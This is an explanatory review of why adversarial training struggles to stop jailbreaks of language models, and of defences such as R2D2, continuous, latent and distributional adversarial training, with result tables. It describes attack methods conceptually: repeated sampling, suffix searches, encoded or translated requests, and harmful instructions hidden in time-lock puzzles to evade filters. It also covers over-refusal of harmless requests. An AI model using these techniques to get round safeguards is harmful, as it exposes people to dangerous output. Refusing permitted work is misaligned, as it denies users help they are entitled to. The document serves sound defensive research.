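Better searches and broader training data would fix many of the failures of adversarial training, but some researchers expect the attacker to keep an advantage even then. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, for any behaviour that training has made rare but not impossible, some prompt will bring it out. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argues that jailbreaks may be inherent to existing methods of safety training. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues) warns that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress, partly because training on known attacks produces no security that anyone can analyse formally.

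None of them claims to prove that every possible training method must fail. But their arguments, and some older ones about image classifiers, would apply even to a developer who had a perfect optimiser and didn't stop too soon.

### Repeated tries

The simplest argument needs only arithmetic. If each independent attempt works with probability $p$, then the probability that at least one of $n$ attempts works is

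$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose training has brought $p$ down to 0.1%. An attacker who tries 100 times has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance rises to 63% after 1,000 tries and 95% after 3,000. Only $p=0$ would stop an attacker with unlimited tries, and training does not guarantee reaching zero.

Models do seem to keep small probabilities of this kind. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, took many samples of a model's replies to the same query and found that many queries had a small chance, often below 1%, of producing the unwanted behaviour. This was true even of jailbreaks that the model usually refused. If an attacker makes one attempt with each of $n$ queries, and query $i$ works with probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one success is

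$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

Much of the risk often comes from the few largest $p_i$. For example, if 99 queries each have a 0.01% chance of working and one has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one works is 5.9%, and most of that comes from the one query.

Both formulas assume that the attempts are independent, but they often aren't. If a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, sending the prompt 1,000 times amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct replies to check that the attempts were different. Requests also differ in difficulty, so a failed first attempt is evidence that the next will fail too. The table shows how much this matters. In each row, the first attempt works on 0.1% of requests on average. The figures are calculated, not measured, and give the share of requests for which at least one attempt has worked.

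| | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 0.1% chance | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| Chances vary widely between requests | 9.1% | 50% | 91% |
| Half the requests have a 0.2% chance, half have none | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| The reply to a request never changes | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The second row uses a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 999, which puts most requests near zero and a few well above the average. For a given average, variation between requests can only lower the attacker's total, because $(1-p)^n$ is a convex function of $p$. It also slows the decline in the share of requests where every try has failed. That share shrinks exponentially in the first row, but in the second it is $999/(999+n)$, so for large $n$ the attacker needs about ten times as many tries to cut it by a factor of ten.

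Measurements on language models look more like the second row. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) tested an attack that keeps sampling random variations of a prompt until one works. It fitted the attack success rate after $N$ samples with the curve $-\log(\text{success rate})=aN^{-b}$. When the success rate is close to 100%, the left-hand side is roughly the share of requests on which the attack has not yet succeeded. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law, but accepts as well established that averaging over requests with different success rates produces curves of this general kind.

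Correlation can also favour the attacker. If an attacker studies each failure and adjusts the next attempt, $p_i$ will rise, and the formula for equal $p$ will underestimate the risk to the developer.

The arithmetic leaves out cost. The attacker needs about $1/p$ tries to reach a 63% chance of success, so if further training reduced $p$ from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the attacker would need a million tries instead of 1,000. At a hypothetical price of one cent per try, the attack would cost $10,000 instead of $10, and a million suspicious requests would give the developer many chances to notice. The developer can also estimate the risk in advance. In Jones and colleagues' tests on misuse, forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time, although the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers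 think this sort of probabilistic safety may be enough.

### A prompt for every surviving behaviour

An attacker who chooses the prompt well could do far better than one who just keeps trying. Wolf and colleagues prove this for models with a particular structure. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness, and define a model's behaviour as the average score of the sentences it would write. They then express the model's probability distribution over texts, $P$, as a mixture:

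$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

Here $P_-$ is an ill-behaved component, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. For example, a model trained on texts by rude and polite writers might almost always continue in the polite style but keep a small weight on the rude one.

Since one can split any distribution into two parts, the theorem needs two further conditions. The first is that $P_-$ has an average score of at most $\gamma$, a negative number, after every possible prompt. The second is that text from $P_-$ stays recognisable however long it gets. If $s_1,\dots,s_k$ are sentences drawn from $P_-$, the next one must satisfy

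$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P_-(s_{k+1}\mid s_1\dots s_k)}{P_+(s_{k+1}\mid s_1\dots s_k)}\right]>\beta\quad\text{for every }k,$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number. In other words, each new sentence adds at least a fixed amount of evidence, on average, that the text came from $P_-$.

Under these conditions, however small $\alpha$ is, and for any $\varepsilon>0$, there is a prompt after which the model's average score is below $\gamma+\varepsilon$. Its length in sentences is

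$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right).$$

The proof rests on Bayes' rule. A prompt $s$ changes the odds between the two components from $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ to

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

For a passage of $k$ sentences drawn from $P_-$, the logarithm of the second fraction is more than $\beta k$ on average, so it must be at least $\beta k$ for some such passage. Using that passage as a prompt multiplies the odds by at least $e^{\beta k}$. Once almost all the weight is on $P_-$, the model behaves almost exactly like $P_-$, and the formula gives the prompt length at which the remaining difference falls below $\varepsilon$.

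Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a billion and $\beta$ is 5. Four sentences raise the weight of the ill-behaved component to about 33%, and five raise it to about 99%. If the developer then trained the model until $\alpha$ was a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only 1.4 more sentences on average. An attacker who relied on repeated tries would need a thousand times as many after a thousandfold cut in $p$.

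Other precautions also make the required prompt longer but don't rule it out. If the developer generates 100 replies and shows the user only the best, the guaranteed length grows by $(\log 100)/\beta$, or about one sentence in this example. Under some extra assumptions, placing the developer's instructions before the user's text adds an amount proportional to the length of those instructions.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. Nobody can extract $P_-$ from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of the chat version to make disagreeable statements and prompted the original with the copy's sentences. The original turned disagreeable after about three sentences, close to the length they had estimated from the theory. $\beta$ was also about five times larger in the chat model than in the version before safety training. This may mean that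 training makes a behaviour rarer but easier to bring out, although they leave that as a conjecture. Llama 2 is now long out of date, and making a model disagreeable is probably easier than getting a detailed answer to a dangerous question. The theorem covers only the next sentence the model writes.

The theorem also doesn't establish how hard the prompt is to find. The proof uses a passage from $P_-$, but an attacker can't normally sample from $P_-$ alone. Sampling from the whole model yields a passage from $P_-$ with probability $\alpha$, so the attacker in the example above would need about a billion samples to find the five sentences. Wolf and colleagues avoided this because they had the model's weights and could make a disagreeable copy. An attacker facing a closed model would need a substitute for that copy, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that one would work.

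The conditions on $P_-$ also come close to assuming the conclusion. If adversarial training produced a model that behaved well after every prompt, the theorem implies that the model would have no component meeting those conditions. Language models normally give every possible sentence a probability above zero, which is all the argument from repeated tries needs, but this doesn't imply that they contain a component that stays bad in every context and becomes steadily easier to recognise. The theorem therefore applies to training that makes bad behaviour rarer but leaves such a component in place. Adversarial training is an attempt to remove that component, and how far it succeeds is an empirical question.

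### Why training might leave something behind

Wei and colleagues propose two reasons why unwanted behaviour survives safety training. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing conflicts with the other two. One such attack worked on 8 of 32 harmful requests put to GPT-4. A control version that reversed the conflicting instructions worked on none.

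They trace the conflict to the training objective. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, with a reward for good replies and a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A simplified version of that objective is to choose the reply probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and KL measures how far the two distributions differ. The exact solution is

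$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

An exponential is never zero, so any reply that was possible before training is still possible afterwards, even with a perfect optimiser. If the reward for a harmful reply is $10\lambda$ lower than the reward for a refusal, training makes the harmful reply about 22,000 times less likely relative to the refusal. However, the developer can make it even less likely by doubling the difference in reward, which raises the factor to about 485 million, or by weakening or dropping the penalty. Wei and colleagues themselves suggest building human values into the model from the start of training, so that safety doesn't have to be added on top.

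The second cause is mismatched generalisation, where a model has capabilities that its safety training doesn't cover. A model learns to read many languages, formats and codes from its original training data, but its developer uses far fewer examples to teach it when to refuse. The publisher's chatbot might learn from English examples to keep the detective novel's ending secret, then reveal it to a reader who asks in Welsh.

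Wei and colleagues tested this with requests written in a text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3% of them because it usually couldn't understand the request, and 91% of its replies were too confused to classify. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful answers to 34%. The more capable model had a weakness that the less capable one lacked, and Wei and colleagues expect more such weaknesses as models acquire new abilities that attackers can combine.

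For both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each of the 32 requests. A further test used only the three most successful attacks, on 317 requests that had played no part in designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96% of the requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed, but other attacks worked.

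Those rates are out of date, because both models are from 2023 and developers have since trained on far more varied attacks, including those that GPT-Red wrote for GPT-5.6. The explanation has held up better. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model can resist one at a time, provide support for mismatched generalisation. Still, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for these failures are not understood well enough. Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data of the closed models they tested, so they could confirm their account only indirectly.

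Mismatched generalisation would make the attacker's advantage permanent only if safety training always lagged behind the model's other abilities. Wei and colleagues make the narrower claim that larger models and more data won't close the gap on their own. A chatbot that has learned to refuse certain English sentences will fail in Welsh. If it has learned to check whether its answer would reveal the murderer, that check could work in any language it can write, including ones missing from its safety training. The main dispute is over which kind of model adversarial training tends to produce.

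### The extra data that robustness needs

A perfect optimiser still has to learn from a limited number of examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that robustness can require far more examples than ordinary accuracy. In the paper's main example, each input has $d$ numerical features and belongs to one of two classes. Inputs in one class are scattered around a centre $\theta$, and inputs in the other around $-\theta$. The features of $\theta$ are typically about 1 in size, and the random noise in each feature has size $\sigma$, proportional to $d^{1/4}$. When $d$ is large, a single feature reveals very little about the class, but all the features together identify it.

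For ordinary accuracy of 99%, one labelled example is enough, because the learner can use it as an estimate of the centre. Now let an attacker shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon$. After $n$ examples, the learner's estimate of each feature is still off by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The evidence for the correct class adds up to about $d$ over all the features. By pushing each feature against the learner's estimate, errors included, the attacker can remove about $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ of it. The learner keeps some evidence only if

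$$\frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}<1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n>\varepsilon^2\sigma^2\approx\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}.$$

This calculation is rough, but Schmidt and colleagues prove that it has the right form. A number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ is enough. If the number is smaller by a factor of about $\log d$, every learning algorithm has an error close to 50% under attack, no better than guessing. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, inputs with 100 times as many features need about ten times as many examples.

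The result depends heavily on the data. In a second example, every feature is either +1 or −1. Classifiers that only add up weighted features again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of the two values needs no more examples than it would without an attacker, because rounding removes any change smaller than 1. Handwritten digits are close to this case because their pixels are mostly black or white. Schmidt and colleagues added a simple rounding step for these images and achieved nearly the best robustness then known against moderate changes.

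It isn't clear what either example implies for text, because a jailbreak doesn't shift every word by a small amount, and developers of language models can generate more training attacks when they run out. In any case, the theorem sets a requirement for robustness but leaves open whether a developer can meet it. Collecting more data may not solve the problem, though. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that more data can either raise or lower an adversarially trained model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

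### Filtering prompts instead

If a model can't learn to refuse every attack, the developer could put a filter in front of it to catch harmful prompts. Wei and colleagues doubted that a simple filter would work, because it would miss requests written in an encoding it can't decode. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

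Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a language model and a second source of prompts that make this model produce harmful output, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell prompts from the two sources apart.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from the 1990s. These puzzles are quick to make, but solving one takes a set amount of computation. In the best-known version, the solver has to square a number repeatedly, and each step depends on the last, so extra computers don't help. The attacker hides a harmful instruction inside a puzzle, then hides the puzzle in the random word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to recover the instruction and follow it, but a filter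 that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

Like most cryptographic results, this one depends on an assumption, in this case that time-lock puzzles are as slow to solve as cryptographers believe. It also shows only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, since it has to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. But they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before, citing a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum that used a seemingly theoretical flaw to steal over $60 million.

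The theorem does not cover a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that such a filter would be expensive and would itself need to be made safe. They also prove a result about filters that check the model's output, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. That result concerns harm that is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. They point out that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to see. For example, the publisher could block any reply that names the murderer.

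None of this shows that training fails. If anything, Ball and colleagues' theorem supports training the model itself, since they conclude that no safeguard outside the model can guarantee safety and that a model's judgement has to be part of the model.

### Robustness against usefulness

A chatbot that refuses everything is immune to jailbreaks. The developer's difficulty is to make a model both robust and useful, and these aims can conflict even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove this for a simple classification task. As in Tramèr and Boneh's toy example, each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature matches the correct label with probability $p$, and the weak ones together identify it almost perfectly. The attacker can shift every feature slightly, which is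 enough to make the weak features point to the wrong label but not enough to change the strong one. Under these conditions, a classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has an accuracy under attack of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

Suppose $p$ is 95% and the classifier is right on 99% of ordinary inputs. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of inputs. Since the classifier is wrong on only 1% of all inputs, it must be right on at least four-fifths of that 5%, which requires following the weak features over the strong one. If the attacker then reverses the weak features, the strong feature is right and the weak ones are wrong in 95% of inputs. The classifier still follows the weak ones at least four times out of five, so it is right on at most a fifth of that 95%, or 19% of all inputs. A classifier that used only the strong feature would be right on 95% of inputs with or without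 the attacker.

More data wouldn't remove the conflict between robustness and accuracy, because it comes from the task itself. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a task for which no classifier is both robust and highly accurate, and the conflict may be weaker in real tasks. In their experiments with small sets of images, adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy, though the benefit faded as the sets grew. Howe and colleagues' text classifiers mostly kept their accuracy on unattacked emails after adversarial training.

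Chatbots face a version of this conflict that does hold for any optimiser. Suppose the publisher allows its chatbot to discuss the ending with reviewers but not with other readers, and the chatbot has only the user's word for who they are. If 90% of the people who claim to be reviewers are honest, a chatbot that believes every claim reveals the ending to the other 10%, and one that believes no claim turns away the honest 90%. Training can't improve on this choice if both groups write the same words. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* mentions a similar case, in which the user claims that a harmful request is for education or research. The publisher could avoid this choice by checking who its users are, but that requires information from outside the prompt.

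In practice, the drawback is over-refusal. Claude v1.3 resisted all the role-play attacks in Wei and colleagues' tests, but it also refused a harmless request placed in the same role-play prompts. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that giving more weight to safety feedback in training often makes a model refuse more and become less useful. Hu and colleagues' adversarial training of Llama-3-8B had the same side effect.

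Some researchers think the option of refusing gives the defender an advantage. A chatbot under attack only has to avoid certain outputs, whereas an image classifier still has to give the right label. Rando and colleagues, describing a view other than their own, note that this might make jailbreaks easier to defend against than attacks on image classifiers. A developer might accept many mistaken refusals on a small set of extremely dangerous subjects.

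The loss of usefulness that comes with robustness isn't fixed, either. Hu and colleagues trained one model only on continuous attacks and another on varied prompts as well. The first was far easier to attack, yet did no better on harmless requests. Even if some conflict between robustness and usefulness is unavoidable, the first model could have become much more robust without becoming less useful.

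## The case that past training was too weak and too narrow

Some researchers blame the offence–defence gap on the adversarial training methods developers have used so far, which they say rely on weak searches for attacks and a narrow range of prompts. They think both problems can be solved. The theorem that some prompt can trigger any behaviour that survives training doesn't refute them, because it assumes the model has an ill-behaved component, which better training might remove.

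Their evidence comes from methods that appeared between 2024 and 2026, most of which addressed a weakness in earlier ones. All the experiments used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, which is small for a commercial chatbot.

### Running the suffix search during training

The first attempts to train chatbots on attacks were disappointing. In 2023, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* reported a negative result from training on a fixed list of harmful prompts, without searching for new attacks as the model changed. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) added such a search with Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which runs the suffix search GCG throughout training.

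The main obstacle was time. GCG needed 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters, using an A100, a powerful data-centre processor. Eight fresh attacks would have taken 160 minutes, and the training run had 500 updates. Mazeika and colleagues borrowed a shortcut from research on images, which is to keep improving old attacks:

1. Start with a pool of 180 attacks, each aimed at a particular harmful reply.
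2. Draw eight from the pool and improve each one with five more steps of GCG against the current model.
3. Update the model on the improved attacks and on ordinary conversations.
4. Return the attacks to the pool. After every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool, so that the attacks stay varied.

Training took 16 hours on eight A100s. The table compares the resulting model with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base model without adversarial training, and with Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had given ordinary safety training. It shows the share of test cases in which each attack worked, across 400 harmful requests.

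| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| AutoDAN (an algorithm that evolves disguises) | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| PAIR (a second model rewrites the request) | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP (a branching version of PAIR) | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |
| Plain request | 65.8% | 14.2% | 0.8% |

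R2D2 improved on Zephyr in every row, but the gain was small for PAIR and TAP, the attacks least like the one in training. Llama 2 did better than R2D2 against everything except suffixes. That comparison is a little unfair to R2D2, since Llama 2 had Meta's safety training and Zephyr complied with two-thirds of plain requests.

In the same table, the R2D2 model complied with 14.2% of plain requests but only 5.5% of requests with an optimised suffix. For requests about an accompanying text, the figures were 48% and 21%. The suffix is supposed to help the attacker, so these results suggest that the model had partly learned to refuse whenever a prompt contained one. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may need to train on several different attacks.

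On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, R2D2 scored 6.0 out of 10, against 6.5 for a standard chat model built from the same base. Xhonneux and colleagues found a much larger loss of usefulness than this half-point gap suggests. Safety tests usually include the hidden markers that show a chatbot where the user's message begins, but common knowledge tests leave them out. A model can therefore refuse almost everything in conversation and still score well on knowledge tests.

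With the markers in place, R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when asked "Could you please tell me a story?" It also answered politely worded harmful requests. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so the model had learned to refuse commands. Xhonneux and colleagues found the same pattern in their own models, though these refused far fewer harmless requests.

### Attacking vectors instead of words

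Xhonneux and colleagues wanted to avoid the slow search through text. A language model begins by turning each token $v_i$ of a prompt into a vector $E(v_i)$. Their continuous attack adds a small vector $\delta_i$ to each of these, so the model receives

$$E(v_1)+\delta_1,\;\dots,\;E(v_n)+\delta_n,\qquad \|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon.$$

They set $\varepsilon$ to between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token's vector. Because vectors can change gradually, the search can follow the gradient, as it does for images:

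$$\delta \leftarrow \delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_{\delta}\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)\bigr)$$

Each step of size $\alpha$ makes the harmful reply $\hat{y}$ more likely. Ten steps take 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for one of R2D2's five-step updates, so each attack needs about 128 times less computation. Xhonneux and colleagues claim that training as a whole needs at least 299 times less.

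Xhonneux and colleagues tested two ways of training on these attacks. One, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses the three-part loss described earlier. The term that penalises the harmful reply has no lower limit, so the model could keep reducing its loss by making that reply less likely, even after this had stopped helping. They therefore added a cut-off.

The other method, continuous-adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO), has a stopping point built in. It compares the trained model $f_\theta$ under attack with the original model $f_{\theta_0}$ on the unattacked prompt:

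$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y}\mid x)},\qquad \text{loss}=\Bigl(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Bigr)^2$$

Here $h$ measures how far training has shifted the odds from the harmful reply towards the safe reply $y$. The loss is lowest when $h=1/(2\beta)$. If $\beta$ is 0.25, for example, the loss is lowest when the odds of the safe reply are about 7.4 times their original value, and pushing them higher increases it. This limit keeps the model close enough to the original that CAPO needs no separate set of ordinary questions.

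Neither method used a text attack in training, yet both made models more resistant to GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. PAIR worked on 40% of requests for R2D2 and 10% for a Zephyr model trained with CAT, though it still often worked on two of the four CAT models. No attack worked on Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, after CAPO. But that test had only 40 requests, and an attack with a true success rate of 7% would fail on all 40 about one time in twenty. Fine-tuning with CAPO but without the attacks it uses in training gave no extra robustness, so the improvement came from those attacks.

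A version of CAPO that used one-step attacks to save compute gave similar robustness and slightly worse usefulness. The catastrophic overfitting seen in image classifiers trained on one-step attacks did not occur in this experiment.

The transfer from vectors to text is surprising because a change of 5% to 10% in a token's vector is probably too small to turn it into another token. The continuous attack also never adds tokens, whereas a suffix attack does. The min–max formula therefore gives no guarantee against text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the loss under continuous attack closely tracked the loss under GCG (a correlation of 0.99), but only across a few versions of one small model. These results are from 2024, and later tests found a large gap in the protection.

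### Perturbing the inner layers

A language model processes its input through dozens of layers, and the perturbation can go into any of them. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) perturb the middle layers, hoping to protect the model against failures that nobody has anticipated.

They reason that the middle layers represent a prompt in a compressed, abstract form. The publisher's chatbot might reveal the murderer's name if a prompt asks for it in a play, in a letter or in Welsh. These prompts share few words, but they may all work by putting the model into a similar internal state, in which it treats the question as harmless. A developer who produces that state directly and trains the model to keep the secret anyway could defend against all three prompts without having thought of any of them.

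Casper and colleagues tested the idea on kinds of attack they had left out of training and on trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in a model by tampering with its training data. They call the method a promising tool against such failures. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, the method made text-generating models more likely to forget their triggers in some cases.

The original attack only tried to make the model's output worse in general. Later in 2024, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues developed a targeted version, which aims for a particular harmful reply. If $h(x)$ is the model's internal state at some layer after reading prompt $x$, the attack replaces it with

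$$h'(x)=h(x)+r\,\frac{u}{\|u\|},$$

where $r$ is the strength of the push and $u$ is the direction that makes the harmful reply most likely. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) argues that perturbing inner layers can activate hidden failures that have no examples in the training data.

Other versions skip the search. Refusal-feature adversarial training, from 2025, computes the model's average internal state for harmless prompts and subtracts the average for harmful ones. Adding the difference to a harmful prompt's state makes it resemble a harmless prompt's state, and the model is trained to refuse anyway. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) similarly removes the features associated with refusal during training.

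Such training helps only if real attacks change the model's internal state in roughly the way the training attack does. Hu and colleagues tested the targeted method on Llama-3-8B in 2026. GCG worked on 9% of harmful behaviours and random changes to the prompt worked on none, but prompts from their diffusion language model worked on 94%. Those prompts are ordinary sentences, which a method built on abstract representations ought to handle well.

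### Generating a wider range of prompts

Hu and colleagues call their remedy distributional adversarial training (DAT). It combines the varied prompts and continuous attacks described earlier by generating new prompts and starting a continuous attack from each one.

The generator works backwards from the harmful reply. In principle, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a prompt $x$ given a reply $\hat{y}$:

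$$p(x\mid\hat{y})=\frac{p(\hat{y}\mid x)\,p(x)}{p(\hat{y})}$$

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can easily calculate $p(\hat{y}\mid x)$, the probability of a reply given a prompt. Finding likely prompts for a given reply, however, would mean searching through all possible prompts. With a diffusion language model, the developer can supply the reply and have the model fill in the prompt. For the publisher's chatbot, the reply might be "The murderer was the gardener", and the model might fill in a quiz question, a note from a book club or a request for a plot summary.

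Hu and colleagues generated prompts with a diffusion model called LLaDA. They tried the prompts on the model they were about to train and had an automated judge score the replies. They kept the best 16 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, giving them 1,600 for training.

Some researchers distinguish attacks that exploit one model's peculiarities from prompts that would naturally lead many models to give a harmful reply. GCG suffixes are mostly of the first kind. Diffusion prompts seem closer to the second, because prompts aimed at Llama-3-8B worked much more often on five other models than GCG suffixes or random alterations did. Diffusion also produced the most varied prompts of the three methods, with an average similarity of 0.178 between pairs, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

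Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y},\;x\sim p(x\mid\hat{y})}\Bigl[\max_{\delta}\bigl(\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\bigr)\Bigr]+\lambda K(\theta).$$

The average is over the generated prompts, and the maximum represents the continuous attack on each one. The last term, $K(\theta)$, measures how far the model's answers to ordinary questions have moved from the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. Hu and colleagues put no practical limit on the perturbation's size and controlled its strength through the number of search steps, using 20 for Llama-3-8B and 40 for Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from Alibaba.

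The table shows the share of 100 harmful behaviours on which each attack worked. PAIR, GCG and the diffusion prompts are the same attacks as before. "Repeats" means sampling 1,000 replies to the plain request, and "alterations" means 1,000 random variations of that request. MixAT, a 2025 method, trains on text and continuous attacks together.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Alterations | Repeats | Diffusion | Any of five |
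|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B**, original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| Continuous attacks | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Targeted latent attacks | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |
| **Qwen2.5-14B**, original | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% |
| Continuous attacks | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% |
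| MixAT | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% |

DAT did far better than the other methods when the attacker could use any of the five attacks. For Qwen, the attack success rate was 18% with DAT and 75% with MixAT. After adversarial training of any kind, sampling 1,000 replies per behaviour produced a harmful one for at most 2% of behaviours, which is encouraging for defenders worried about attackers who can keep trying.

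However, DAT's lead comes entirely from the diffusion prompts, and the same method generated DAT's training data. On Llama-3-8B, the other four attacks together broke at most 10 behaviours for MixAT and at least 8 for DAT, so they provide no evidence that DAT is better. On Qwen the two are about equal. A fairer test would use natural-sounding prompts from a different source. The test prompts also came from a fixed set of 1,024, and an attacker who generated more, or chose them for the hardened model, could probably succeed more often.

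Hu and colleagues reasonably argue that earlier training missed a large region of ordinary language, and the 75% to 94% success rates against earlier methods support this. Even MixAT, which trains on more than one kind of attack, missed most of that region. Hu and colleagues never claimed that diffusion prompts would make a model better at resisting suffixes, which training on continuous attacks already handles.

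The usefulness scores below are the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests the model answered (XSTest) and the shares of questions it got right on a general knowledge test (MMLU) and a harder set of science questions (ARC-Challenge).

| Model and training | XSTest | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B**, original | 66.0% | 63.8% | 53.0% |
| Continuous attacks | 46.4% | 63.7% | 52.0% |
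| Targeted latent attacks | 44.4% | 61.9% | 48.5% |
| MixAT | 45.6% | 61.2% | 51.3% |
| DAT | 46.4% | 63.9% | 52.1% |
| **Qwen2.5-14B**, original | 74.8% | 78.9% | 61.9% |
| Continuous attacks | 54.4% | 78.7% | 60.7% |
| MixAT | 38.8% | 77.8% | 61.9% |
| DAT | 46.4% | 77.3% | 58.4% |

The models retained their knowledge fairly well, but every method made them refuse many more harmless requests. Qwen refused a quarter of the XSTest requests before training and more than half with DAT, a rate few users would accept in a general-purpose chatbot.

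The developer can choose a different balance. Hu and colleagues trained a range of Llama models with different values of $\lambda$ and different numbers of search steps. When they tuned DAT to answer nearly as many harmless requests as the original model, it was still about as resistant to diffusion prompts as models trained with earlier methods. That is progress, but those earlier models failed against diffusion prompts on at least 77% of behaviours, so a DAT model tuned this way would still be easy to attack.

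### More varied attacks on the model's internal state

In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues tested DAT and several latent methods against attacks that Hu and colleagues had not used. One translated harmful requests into other languages, and another disguised them as coding tasks. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B. The middle columns show the average harmfulness score, from 0 to 100, that an automated judge gave the replies, and the last column shows the share of borderline but harmless requests that the model refused.

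| Training | Other languages | Coding tasks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
| Targeted latent attacks | 4.2 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| DAT | 4.1 | 19.0 | 27.4% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 3.5 | 8.3 | 19.5% |

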